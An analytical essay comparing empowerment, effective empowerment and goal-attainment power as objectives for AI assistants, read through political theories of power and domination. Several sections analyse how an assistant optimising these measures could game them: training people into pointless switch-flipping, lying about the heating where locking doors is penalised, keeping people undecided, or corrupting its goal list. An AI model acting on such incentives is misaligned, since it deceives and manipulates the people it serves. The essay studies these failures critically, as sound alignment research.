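
Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example of empowerment without goal revelation is the board of seven useless switches. Over three steps, the board gives the person 9 bits of empowerment, while access to four goals gives about 3.70. If the goals are four rooms and the robot can enable either the board or the doors, the 3.70 bits come from 13 possible paths, since the person can enter any one room at any of the three steps, or never enter one.

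In general, with m switches, N goals and T steps, the board scores T · log₂(m + 1) bits and the doors score log₂(NT + 1). The board scores higher whenever there are more switches than goals, and the gap can grow without limit. Over ten steps, seven switches score 30 bits and the four doors about 5.4. Using the switches to signal which room the person wants wouldn't justify the higher score, because identifying one of four goals takes only 2 bits and, in this example, the signal wouldn't open a door.

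Effective empowerment does better here than the original measure. A person who keeps trying the disabled doors changes nothing, so their realised influence is zero. With the doors enabled, it is 2 bits on average across people with different goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply their objection to ESR as well as to the earlier methods. The objection applies if people give up on the doors and start flipping the switches at random, which can give them a realised influence of 9 bits. An assistant that had trained people to do this would then score higher than one that let them leave the hall.

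The other counterexample counts against both versions of empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface with two goals, where the person attains whichever goal they pursue 90% of the time. The rest of the time, the interface produces a failure that looks the same for both goals. The researchers then swap the outcomes, so that pursuing either goal produces the other one.

A drinks machine might have one button for tea and another for coffee, and dispense nothing one time in ten. When a drink does come out, an onlooker learns which drink the person wanted, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If somebody wires the buttons backwards, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits for an onlooker who knows about the wiring, but the person never gets the drink they wanted.

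The table compares the two examples. The empowerment figures for the drinks machine follow from the definition, assuming that the person must press one of the two buttons. They are not from the paper.

| Situation | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Floor from attainment | Chance of attaining the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors enabled | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 100% |
| Switches enabled | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
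| Machine wired correctly | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| Machine wired backwards | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |

Mutual information depends on whether different actions lead to different results, not on which action leads to which result. Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan noticed a simple version of this in 2022 while working on interfaces that learn from their users. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recount, they pointed out that randomly shuffling a user's key assignments leaves the information between commands and next states unchanged. They assumed that people give noisier commands through an unintuitive interface, so they added a second information term that measures how closely the user's commands depend on the situation.

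The backwards machine is a less serious problem if people can adapt. Most people would work out the wiring after one or two cups and press the other button. The 0% in the table assumes that the person keeps pressing the labelled button, which is reasonable for a single visit but much less so for the machine in their own office. Empowerment, by contrast, is calculated over every possible way of behaving, which amounts to assuming that the person already knows how the machine works.

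Neither example contradicts the ESR theorem. The useless switches violate its assumption that every pattern of switches is as likely to matter as any room. The backwards machine violates its assumption that people choose actions according to the reward those actions actually bring. The theorem holds for people who understand their surroundings and care about every detail of them. An assistant can't tell from the empowerment score whether it is working with such people.

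Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that Claude, a language model, did the mathematical derivations and drafted the text, and that one of them then revised the draft. Both examples are small enough to check by hand.

### How often the measures disagree

Counterexamples prove that two measures can diverge, but not how often they do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, the simulated person had eight actions, each leading to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the person took whichever action was most likely to produce the goal they held.

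The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits per state, goal revelation 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274 bits. The same state out of 50 scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe this agreement as close to a coin flip, which is harsh, since two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time. The misses were also mostly narrow, as the state with the most goal revelation ranked, on average, above 98% of the others in empowerment. For an assistant, the comparison between empowerment and attainment matters most. Their rank correlation was 0.58, so, ignoring ties, the two measures put a random pair of states in the same order about 79% of the time.

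Empowerment was a fair guide to attainment in these environments, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that the simulation favours agreement between the two. Every outcome was a goal, so there were no useless switches, and the link between goals and outcomes was not scrambled. Adding useless switches or scrambling that link can eliminate the agreement. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation also fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. A real house has far more outcomes, and most of them are not goals for anyone.

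### Counting goals instead of states

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose replacing empowerment with a measure that supplies the attainment end of the chain. They represent a goal as the set of all states in which the person would have what they wanted. For example, "the room is clean" is one goal, however many arrangements of furniture it includes.

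For each goal g on a list, they ask how likely the person would be to reach it if they pursued it. The answer, C_g(s), is 1 if the goal already holds in state s. Otherwise it is γ times the average value of C_g in the next state, or zero if the interaction ends with the goal unmet. Since γ is slightly below 1, a goal that takes longer to reach counts for a little less. Goal-attainment power is then:

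I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ

The sum includes every goal on the list. If the person can immediately achieve any one of k goals, their power is about log₂ k bits, so the scale is comparable to that of empowerment.

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which makes the measure favour reliability. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. If one building has four doors that each open half the time, and another has two doors that always open, both would score 1 bit with ζ at 1 and no discounting. With ζ at 2, the building with four unreliable doors scores 0 bits, because each door contributes only a quarter to the sum, while the other building still scores 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from a set of axioms, including that every goal on the list counts equally and that adding an unreachable goal changes nothing.

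Goal-attainment power ranks both counterexamples correctly. When the robot enables the switches instead of the doors, the chance of reaching each of the four rooms falls from 1 to 0, and no number of switches makes up for it. When somebody wires the drinks machine backwards, the chance of getting the drink one wants falls from 0.9 to 0. (The logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by requiring the list to cover every state, so that at least one goal always holds already.)

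Goal-attainment power gives the switches no value only because they are not on the list. Suppose, in a calculation that is not from either paper, that the list contained the four rooms and every pattern of the seven switches. A person can produce 64 patterns in three steps, counting the one they start with, so enabling the board would be worth 6 bits. Enabling the doors would be worth about 2.3 bits, for the four rooms and the existing pattern. Goal-attainment power would then wrongly rank the board above the doors, as empowerment does.

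Heitzig and Potham prove a more general connection for a single choice. Goal-attainment power is never smaller than empowerment if every outcome is a goal, ζ is 1 and the person is perfectly rational. The difference between the two measures therefore comes mostly from the list of goals and the allowance for human error.

That allowance requires a model of how people behave when they pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham use it to work out how many options a robot should offer. If the person sometimes picks the wrong option, and does so more often as the number of options grows, the best number is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β again measures how reliably they choose. With β and ζ both at 2, this gives about six options, and the person's power is about 1.1 bits, again without discounting. With fifty options, their power falls to about −0.2 bits, which is worse than having no choice. Empowerment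 would keep rising with the number of options, reaching 5.6 bits at fifty.

The backwards machine's score also depends on the model of the person using it. If the model describes someone who always presses the labelled button, their measured power falls sharply, but if it describes someone who learns, most of that power remains. A robot whose model overestimates how well people learn would therefore treat a confusing interface as harmless. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate goal lists and models of behaviour, which they call "wishful thinking". Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot rewarded for this measure can game the choice of goals. Heitzig and Potham's paper is theoretical and leaves tests with real people to later work.

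Checking the measure against records of real use is difficult because nobody can observe how a person would have done with a goal they never held. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a partial substitute that needs only two statistics: how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and how many goals on the list an average interaction satisfies, intended or not. Suppose there are eight goals, people succeed 75% of the time and an average interaction satisfies one goal. A goal chosen at random would then be satisfied one time in eight, and the gap between that rate and 75% implies at least about 1.5 bits of goal revelation. The first statistic still requires finding out which goal each person was pursuing. They recommend using the figure to monitor an assistant but not to train it, since an assistant rewarded for a measurement tends to corrupt that measurement.

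### Which options matter

Heitzig and Potham take inspiration from the economist Amartya Sen, whose capability approach judges how well people are doing by what they are able to do and be. Sen is concerned with the lives people have reason to value, so his approach requires a judgement about which abilities matter. GSDRC, a research service for development agencies, says the approach shaped the United Nations' idea of human development as a process of widening people's choices. Not every choice counted, and the debate was over whether to go beyond three essentials: a long and healthy life, knowledge, and the resources for a decent standard of living.

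In *Resources, Agency, Achievements*, the economist Naila Kabeer (1999) defines social empowerment more narrowly, as the process by which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices acquire it. Her examples in *Gender equality and women's empowerment* (2005) include where to live, whether and whom to marry, whether to have children, and freedom of movement and association. These strategic choices help to frame the smaller choices of everyday life. Her definition also depends on a person's history. Two women with identical options have the same empowerment in bits, but only a woman who was once denied those options has gained social empowerment.

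These distinctions don't affect a count of states. A woman's freedom to marry or not counts as 1 bit, and so does a choice between two scarves. If her family arranged her marriage but gave her two more separate choices between two scarves, her empowerment would rise by a net 1 bit.

A defender of empowerment could answer that this comparison covers only one step. Marriage affects where a person lives, how she spends her days and what money she controls, so over a longer horizon the freedom to decide about it leads to many more distinct states than the freedom to choose a scarf. Kabeer singles out strategic choices for a similar reason, that they frame a person's other choices. But a longer horizon also includes a new choice of scarf every morning, and the formula still counts the states a decision leads to, regardless of what they are like.

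Some strategic choices also reduce the number of states a person can reach. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has far fewer places to go on holiday after having a child. An assistant that maximizes empowerment could therefore have a reason to discourage people from having children, which they don't want it to do. Kabeer's list includes whether to have children because of what that choice means for a person's life, which has little to do with the number of holiday destinations.

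Goal-attainment power allows for the missing judgement, because somebody must write the list of goals, but it counts every goal on the list equally, however important it is. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting each goal by how likely the person is to hold it, which could make the problem worse. People choose what to wear every day and whom to marry perhaps once, so weights based on frequency would make choosing a scarf count for more than choosing a spouse.

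They hope to derive the list from large language models, which encode a great deal about what people generally want. This would avoid collecting data on each individual, but what people want depends partly on what they have been allowed to have. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, opens a chapter on this problem with a passage about the unsanitary quarters where the women of a household lived. A doctor assumed that the conditions caused them constant pain. The narrator, one of the women, explains that the doctor was wrong, because neglect doesn't seem unjust to people who think little of themselves. A list of goals based on what those women asked for might not include clean rooms, and a robot working from it would have no reason to provide them.

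## Power that depends on another's will

Suppose a robot's list of goals includes everything a person wants, and the robot helps with any goal on the list when asked. The person can then achieve whatever they like, but only while the robot, or whoever controls it, is willing to help. Political theorists have long disagreed about whether this dependence reduces a person's power. Part of the disagreement is over whether power is something a person has or a relation between people.

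### Possession, relation and ability

The philosopher Iris Marion Young criticised the assumption that power is "a kind of stuff" that people hold in larger or smaller amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes that assumption to Susan Moller Okin, who listed power with work, prestige and security among the goods that families divide unfairly between husbands and wives. Young objected that power is a relation, so people cannot divide it up like money. She also argued that looking at pairs of people hides the institutions around them, and that power exists only in ongoing action, which a snapshot of who has how much will miss. Finally, she objected that, on this view, domination means a few people holding most of the power, whereas she thought domination persists in modern industrial societies even though power is widely dispersed.

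Empowerment avoids part of this criticism because it depends on the person's surroundings. The same person has 2 bits of empowerment in a corridor with four working doors and 0 bits in a locked room. But the measure still assigns each person a separate number, and an assistant trained on it tries to increase that number.

In 1990, the philosopher Thomas Wartenberg proposed a relational definition of power, under which one agent has power over another if and only if it strategically constrains the other's "action-environment", roughly the options the other has and what follows from each. One of his examples is a teacher who grades students. A bad grade matters because universities and employers pay attention to grades, so the teacher's power over a student depends partly on people outside the classroom.

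Amy Allen's *The Power of Feminist Theory* (1999) starts from a similar definition. In a chapter that appears in *Social Power*, a Wordtrade page of reviews and extracts, she defines power-over as the ability to constrain someone's choices in a nontrivial way. She drops the word "strategically" because she thinks much of men's power over women involves no intention, and some of it persists even when a man intends the opposite. Whether a constraint is nontrivial depends on the circumstances. Eating the last brownie in the house constrains a housemate who also wanted it. This is normally trivial, but it might not be if the housemate were severely malnourished.

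The opposing view defines power as an ability, which a person can have without ever using it. Steven Lukes and Peter Morriss both take this view, and Lukes treats power over others as one ability among many, the ability to impose one's will on them. Lukes had rejected this approach in 1974 because he thought it hid the conflict between those who exercise power and those subject to it, but by 2005 he had changed his mind. Wartenberg and the political theorist Hanna Pitkin hold that power as ability and power over others are fundamentally different concepts and that no single account can cover both.

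Allen defines power in general as the ability or capacity to act, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is right to place her with Lukes. But that placement is incomplete, because she also endorses the view that power is fundamentally relational. She argues that power-to is more basic than power-over or power-with, because anyone who exercises power over another person must be able to bring something about. She treats the three as aspects of a situation rather than separate kinds of power, and a single action can involve all of them. Her broad definition covers both domination and the power that women have, whereas the feminist accounts she had criticized in *Rethinking Power* (1998) stressed only one or the other.

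Pamela Pansardi went further in *Power to and power over* (2012), arguing that power-to refers to social relations just as power-over does, so the two terms describe the same social facts. Morriss replied that people's dependence on one another is an important fact about the world but not part of the concept of power, which remains a concept of ability. *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate* (2017) judged their exchange inconclusive and proposed an intermediate position.

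This dispute matters less for an assistant than one might expect, because Pansardi and Morriss agree that what a person can do often depends on other people. They disagree about whether the word "power" should include that dependence, but either could use a formula that took it into account.

### Where other people enter the formula

Someone who thinks that power is a relation could object that empowerment leaves the relation out. They would say that power over a person consists in how others stand towards that person, including what those others can do to them, whereas empowerment is calculated from one person's actions and the states that follow, with no term for anybody else.

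The best reply is that the formula does depend on other agents. In a house with an assistant, the next state depends on what both of them do, so nobody can calculate the person's empowerment without first settling how the assistant will behave. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make this explicit by averaging over the assistant's policy:

p(s′ | s, a_H) = Σ π_R(a_R | s) · P(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)

Here P is the probability of the next state s′ given both parties' actions, π_R is the assistant's policy, and the sum runs over the assistant's possible actions. The left side describes how the world responds to the person's actions once the assistant's behavior is included, and the person's empowerment is the channel capacity of that response. A robot that carries someone to the kitchen whichever door they try therefore reduces their empowerment to zero.

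The same method can include a landlord, a bus driver or an institution. Some theorists describe power as the way a social system gives some people more scope to act than others. A modeller can represent this too, because a law that bars women from opening bank accounts changes what happens when a woman asks for one.

The formula therefore does include other people, contrary to the objection's premise. A narrower objection still holds, because the calculation takes the maximum over everything the person could do, including things they will never do, but uses only the policy the assistant actually follows. Lukes's point that people can have power without using it therefore applies to the person's own power but not to anyone's power over them.

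### Two assistants that behave alike

An example that is not from any of these works isolates the difference. Ana and Ben cannot walk, and each has a robotic wheelchair that takes them from the corridor to whichever of four rooms they name. Ana's wheelchair cannot refuse, while Ben's can refuse at any time but never does.

If the final state records only where they end up, Ana and Ben each have 2 bits of empowerment. Their effective empowerment is also equal if they make the same requests equally often, since the records of their journeys would be identical. Their goal-attainment power is equal too, because that measure also takes the assistant's policy as given, and under that policy both can reach every room with certainty.

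Philip Pettit's theory of domination does separate them. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) starts with interference in a choice, which means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person is dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will, even if that agent never uses the power.

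The idea goes back to Roman thought about slavery. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit recalls the image of a slave whose gentle master lets him do as he pleases all day, but who is still a slave. Pettit's modern example is an employer who could sack a worker for speaking out about politics but chooses not to. The worker has latitude, he argues, but not liberty, because she speaks only with the employer's permission. Ben, unlike Ana, needs the same kind of permission to go to the kitchen.

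It is less clear who gives that permission. For Pettit, the dominating party must be an agent, either an individual or a group, that knows it has the power to interfere. A wheelchair may not meet those conditions, but a manufacturer that can switch on refusals through a software update does if it knows that it can. If the manufacturer can alter Ana's wheelchair in the same way, she depends on its will as much as Ben does. To be free of domination, she needs a wheelchair that nobody can make refuse at will. A government could also be the dominating party, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination notes that Roman republicans had separate words for domination by the state (*imperium*) and by private parties (*dominium*).

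Other theorists might disagree that Ben is worse off. Allen argues that a basketball coach, who decides who plays and in which position, has power over her players but doesn't dominate them, because she uses that power for their benefit. By that standard, a wheelchair that always takes Ben where he wants to go does not dominate him. But in the chapter on Wordtrade, Allen defines domination as the ability to constrain others to their disadvantage, which fits the coach example awkwardly because most coaches could do that if they wanted to.

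Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book Pettit is answering, accepts that being subject to someone else's power may be objectionable but thinks subordination is the more serious complaint. By subordination he means ranking below another person in a social hierarchy. On his account, only individual human beings can stand in that relation, so neither a wheelchair nor a company could subordinate Ben.

A practical consideration supports Pettit's view here. His test is that people have enough security if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Ben has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the manufacturer, so he may decide not to complain about repair prices or join a lawsuit against the company. He would still have his 2 bits for getting around the house.

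### Scoring the worst policy the assistant could adopt

The obvious repair is to treat the assistant as the formula already treats the person, by considering what it could do. Let Π be the set of policies the assistant could adopt, and take the lowest empowerment that any of them would give the person:

E_worst(s) = min over π_R in Π of E(s | π_R)

Ana's wheelchair can only take her where she asks, so she still has 2 bits. Ben's wheelchair could stay in the corridor whatever he said. His words would then have no effect on where he ended up, so he has 0 bits. These results from the repaired measure match Pettit's account.

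Political theory contains a similar idea. A note in *Power to and power over* quotes Keith Dowding, who follows Brian Barry in defining a person's power as the probability of getting what they want if they act, across all the possible worlds that differ from ours only in what other people want. These would include worlds where the manufacturer wants Ben to stay at home. But Dowding's definition takes a probability across all these worlds, whereas the repair considers only the worst of them.

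The table adds two more wheelchairs to show what follows from using the worst case. These figures are also calculations made for this example.

| Wheelchair | Empowerment under its actual policy | Empowerment under the worst policy it could adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot refuse (Ana's) | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Can refuse any request but never does (Ben's) | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Can refuse to go to two of the rooms but never does | 2 bits | 1.58 bits |
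| Cannot refuse but breaks down on half its journeys | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The main weakness of the repair is that it treats every possible refusal as equally serious. In the worst case, the user of the wheelchair that can refuse two rooms can reach the other two or stay in the corridor, which makes three final states, or about 1.58 bits. The score is the same whether the refused rooms are the bathroom and the kitchen or a study and a box room, although being unable to get to the bathroom is plainly worse.

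Pettit avoids this by ranking choices. He says a person is dominated as a whole, and not just in one choice, when another agent has this power over their basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in their society. His examples include moving house, associating with others and managing one's own affairs. He doesn't think people need protection against every trivial penalty. He also counts two options as the same when no difference between them matters to the person or by convention, such as writing to a newspaper by letter or by email. All of this requires a judgement about importance, and the worst-case formula, like the original, has no place for one.

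The repair also doesn't account for how likely a refusal is or what would prevent it. Suppose one manufacturer could strand its customers on a whim, while another's directors would go to prison for doing so. Both could physically do it, so if Π contains everything physically possible, both companies' customers score 0 bits. For Pettit, laws can provide adequate security without anything close to complete insulation from others, and sometimes social norms or the fear of being shunned can too.

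One could exclude from Π any policy that the manufacturer could not adopt with impunity. The customers protected by the threat of prison would then score 2 bits again, but somebody would have to decide which deterrents were strong enough. Philosophers face the same difficulty in defining domination. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* argues that defining it as the mere capacity to interfere either makes it far too broad or reduces it to actual interference. Almost anyone who visits Ana could hold her wheelchair still. If Π included everything that everyone around her could do, she would score 0 bits too, and the repaired measure would no longer distinguish her from Ben.

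Using probabilities instead of the worst case leads to the opposite problem. If a wheelchair refused one request in a hundred at random, its user would have 1.98 bits, which seems reasonable for a small risk. But Ben's wheelchair never refuses, so the probability of refusal is zero and he again has 2 bits. An average reflects only the refusals that somebody expects, whereas Pettit is concerned with dependence even when refusal is unlikely.

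Using the worst case can also lead to a strange choice of wheelchair. The wheelchair that breaks down on half its journeys scores 1 bit and Ben's perfectly reliable wheelchair scores 0, because a breakdown is not a policy that anyone adopts. Pettit wouldn't count a breakdown as domination either, since it doesn't depend on anyone's will. Still, a person who needed the bathroom quickly could sensibly prefer Ben's. A designer who relied on the worst-case score would always favour removing the ability to refuse, even if that ability would let the wheelchair decline to take someone into a burning room.

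The repair also registers interference mainly when the interference removes options. In Pettit's example of the employer, suppose the state records whether the worker spoke out and whether she still has her job. Speaking out and keeping quiet lead to different states whether the employer sacks no one or sacks everyone who speaks out, so she has 1 bit in both cases. The worst-case score is therefore also 1 bit, which doesn't reflect the employer's power over her. A longer horizon might reveal some of the difference, because losing her income would limit what she could do later. The score can miss lying too. If Ben's wheelchair could tell him falsely that the kitchen was closed but could not refuse to go there, he would score 2 bits even in the worst case, since he could still name the kitchen.

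### Why others cooperate

How secure Ben is depends partly on why his wheelchair never refuses. If the manufacturer needs his business, it loses something if the wheelchair refuses, but if he gets the wheelchair as a gift, the manufacturer may lose nothing by withdrawing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue similarly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well at present because they depend on people's participation.

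People influence these systems explicitly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have a less visible but more important influence because the systems run on human labour and thought. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work to supply it, and can pay for it by doing work that somebody else needs. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%.

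If AI systems came to do most of this work more cheaply, money would by default stop going mainly to workers. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the change harder to resist. Kulveit and colleagues argue that all of this could happen without an AI system seeking power or a sudden jump in ability, and that people could eventually lose their influence for good.

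This argument is about incentives, and there is little direct evidence for or against its central premise. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to recognise how much depends on the need for human work, because nobody has seen a society that doesn't need it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. States also support many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners, though those people can vote and many have relatives who work.

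Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay rich through investments or a universal basic income but lose their say over how the economy develops. Someone living on such payments could have the same empowerment as someone who earns an equal income from an employer who needs her. Unless a worst-case score included what each payer would lose by stopping, it would also be the same for both people, since the state and the employer could both stop paying.

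## Enabling people and directing them

An assistant that could never turn against someone might still do too much for them, or decide for them. Du and colleagues illustrate this problem with their example of a blocked hallway, where clearing the way leaves the person as the main actor, while carrying them through makes them passive. They say that nobody has clearly defined the boundary between assisting people and doing tasks for them. One way to draw it is to distinguish enabling, which widens what a person can bring about and leaves the choice to them, from directing, which influences which available outcome they choose or end up with.

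Suppose the hallway leads to four rooms and heavy objects block the way to all of them. The person makes one decision and ends up in one of the rooms, nothing fails at random, and the final state records only which room they are in. A robot that carries the person to the kitchen whatever they do gives them 0 bits of empowerment. A robot that clears all four paths gives them 2 bits. This example and the variations below are not from the literature, but their values follow from the definitions.

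The formula gives the right result here without any information about what the person wants. It also gives 0 bits when a robot clears only the path to the kitchen, because the person can then go nowhere else, even though they walk there themselves. A robot can direct someone without touching them, and empowerment reflects this when the robot limits where they can go.

### Carrying people on request

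Now suppose the robot carries the person to whichever room they name. The person's four possible actions are spoken requests, each leading to a different room, so they have 2 bits of empowerment, the same as when the robot cleared the paths. Doing things for people on request therefore scores the same as enabling them to act. Clearing the hallway scores higher only when the alternative is a robot that picks the destination itself.

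That is often the right answer. For someone who cannot walk, four clear paths provide no empowerment, while a ride on request provides 2 bits. Few people would say that a taxi takes away its passenger's power to get across town.

A person who stops acting for themselves may still lose the skill, and they depend on the robot continuing to help. They may also lose the chance to notice a mistake. A passenger who misspoke may not find out until they arrive at the wrong room, whereas someone walking there could turn round on the way. Empowerment does not account for such mistakes, however common they are.

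Goal-attainment power does allow for people's mistakes. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who wants a robot to do one of two things and picks the wrong one 10% of the time. The robot commits in advance to how many times the person must confirm an order before it acts, and if any confirmation fails, the person starts again. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 with no confirmation, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two. The robot should therefore ask once, since the time a second question takes outweighs its benefit. Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot maximizing empowerment would have no reason to ask, and that one using a discounted version, as ESR does, would obey right away.

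But goal-attainment power favours whichever of walking and riding is quicker, because it discounts goals more the longer they take to reach. With the four rooms as the only goals, γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, a ten-step walk gives the person 1.71 bits and a five-step ride gives them 1.86. A robot maximising this measure would therefore have a reason to carry people when riding is quicker, even if they would rather walk.

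A defender of empowerment could reply that the problem is what counts as an action. If only bodily movements counted, the passenger would have 0 bits and the walker would still have 2. But anyone who steers a wheelchair by voice would also have 0 bits, which is plainly wrong. Which actions should count depends on what a particular person cares about doing for themselves. For example, someone may want to cook their own dinner but be delighted if a robot does the washing-up.

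The modeller could instead record how the person arrived. A robot that both cleared the paths and offered rides would then make eight outcomes available, or 3 bits, and would score higher than a robot that did only one. But clearing the paths alone and offering rides alone would still score 2 bits each, because the formula only counts outcomes and cannot value arriving on foot more than being carried.

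The problem is worse when the calculation leaves out actions. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* notes that Franzmeyer and colleagues' measure of choice omits them, so, like AvE's variance proxy, it cannot directly distinguish requested rides from random ones.

### Advice and manipulation

Suppose the paths are clear and the robot can talk. Maya is on her way to the bedroom when the robot tells her that the heating there has broken, so she goes to the kitchen instead. The robot has given her useful advice if the heating has broken, but has manipulated her if it hasn't.

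Maya has 2 bits of empowerment throughout both versions because all four rooms remain open to her. Changing only a person's behaviour can't change their empowerment, so the formula doesn't reward good advice or penalise lies.

If the robot locked the other three doors, Maya would also end up in the kitchen, but unlike lying, this would reduce her empowerment from 2 bits to 0. An assistant might have another aim, such as selling her the food in the kitchen, and AvE's reward could include that aim in its term for other requirements. Such an assistant would incur a penalty of 2 bits for locking the doors and none for lying, so the objective would push it from coercion towards deceit.

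Over several steps, the objective even favours some of Maya's choices over others. If the kitchen opens on to four further rooms and the bedroom is a dead end that locks behind her, an assistant trained with AvE would earn more reward by talking her out of going to bed, just as it would by keeping someone talking in a corridor with open doors. It would earn the same reward whether it persuaded her with a true story about the heating or a false one.

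Including Maya's beliefs in the state does not help if they are only recorded at the end. If she can ask the robot one of four questions and each answer leaves her with a different belief, her questions have 2 bits of influence over what she believes, whether the answers are true or false. For the same reason, the wiring of the drinks machine did not affect the mutual information.

A better version would take the maximum over only the options she thinks she has. If the robot falsely told her that three of the doors were locked, her score would fall from 2 bits to 0. If the doors really were locked, her score would already be 0, so telling her would not lower it. This change would penalize lies about what she can do, but not the lie about the heating, because she still believes that she could go to the bedroom and only no longer wants to.

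Goal-attainment power has the same limit. Because its model of Maya's behaviour can include her beliefs, it captures deception about how to reach a goal, but it doesn't capture deception about which goal to have. If the robot convinced her that the kitchen was the bathroom and vice versa, she would miss both whenever she looked for them, and her power would fall from 2 bits to 1. After the lie about the heating, she would still find the bedroom if she pursued it, so her power would stay at 2 bits.

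Even so, modelling beliefs gives a robot some reason to be open with people, a reason that a robot maximizing empowerment would not have. Heitzig and Potham show that their robot would make binding commitments about its future behaviour where it could, because people plan better when they know how it will respond.

They also admit that their objective can reward deceit. The robot might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would leave them less able to reach their goals. Suppose two neighbours would each help to carry a sofa only if they were sure the other was coming. A robot that falsely told each of them that the other had promised to come would get both of them there, and their measured power would rise. Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any gap between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot predicts, which would discourage this lie.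 They are not certain that every such effect is undesirable, since it would occur only when it increased people's overall power as the objective measures it, though the neighbours might reasonably disagree if they discovered the lie.

### Keeping people undecided

Effective empowerment depends on the choices people actually make, so it can fall when a robot directs them. If Maya used to choose evenly among the four rooms and now always goes where the robot recommends, her effective empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0 once the recommendation is known. But it can also fall when nobody is directing people, because their choices stop varying when they have made up their own minds.

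With all the paths clear, each choice leads to its own room, so Maya's effective empowerment equals the entropy of her choice. If she is equally likely to choose any of the four rooms, it is 2 bits. If she goes to the kitchen 97% of the time and to each of the others 1% of the time, it is about 0.24 bits, and if she is certain to go to the kitchen, it is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that someone who follows a definite plan towards a known goal generates no directed information. They conclude that maximizing directed information and pursuing a goal are opposites, because maximizing it requires randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate.

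The obvious defence is that an assistant usually doesn't know a person's goal and should average over the possibilities. If four equally likely goals would send Maya firmly to four different rooms, the average is 2 bits again. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split realised influence into the part that a person's goal explains, which they call goal revelation, and the part that it doesn't. Goal revelation is 2 bits among people who have each firmly chosen a room and 0 bits among people who toss coins, although effective empowerment is 2 bits for both groups.

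However, averaging works only while the assistant remains ignorant. Suppose Maya chooses a room every day and the state records her previous day's choice. If she settles on one room on the first day and keeps to it, she generates 2 bits that day and none afterwards, because yesterday's choice predicts today's. If she chooses afresh every day, she generates 2 bits a day. If we score each choice only by where it takes her that day, to keep the sum simple, and set γ to 0.9, her total is 2 bits if she settles and 20 if she keeps choosing afresh.

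An assistant that only moves blocks can do little to keep someone undecided, but one that talks could do a good deal by mentioning another consideration each time the person seems about to choose. ESR's experiments involved no conversation, so they provide no evidence on whether a trained assistant would learn to do this.

Rewarding goal revelation would remove this incentive, since tossing a coin reveals no goal. But it treats the person's goal as fixed before the interaction begins. Suppose Maya is equally likely to set out for any of the four rooms, but after hearing the news about the heating, she goes to the kitchen whenever she would have gone to bed. Whether the news is true or false, goal revelation falls from 2 bits to 1.5, because an onlooker who sees her in the kitchen can no longer tell which of the two rooms she first wanted.

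The table compares the measures. For effective empowerment, the assistant is assumed to know Maya's habits and what it has told her. For goal-attainment power, the goals are the four rooms and there is no discounting.

| Situation | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot carries Maya to the kitchen whatever she does | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
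| It carries her where she asks, and she chooses evenly | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The paths are clear, and she chooses evenly | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| The paths are clear, and she has firmly decided | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| The paths are clear, and she wants whatever the robot recommends | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| The paths are clear, but she believes the kitchen and bathroom are the other way round | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

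Resolve and obedience get identical scores on all three measures, even though the comparison between them matters most for telling whether an assistant is enabling Maya or directing her.

### When influence supports a person's own judgement

If the robot protected Maya by influencing her as little as possible, it could not warn her about the heating. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar's collection *Relational Autonomy* (2000) takes its title from an umbrella term for feminist accounts which hold that social relationships form people's identities, and that people develop and exercise the ability to govern themselves within those relationships. On this view, people who can make up their own minds are normally influenced by others, and what matters is whether the influence supports or undermines that ability.

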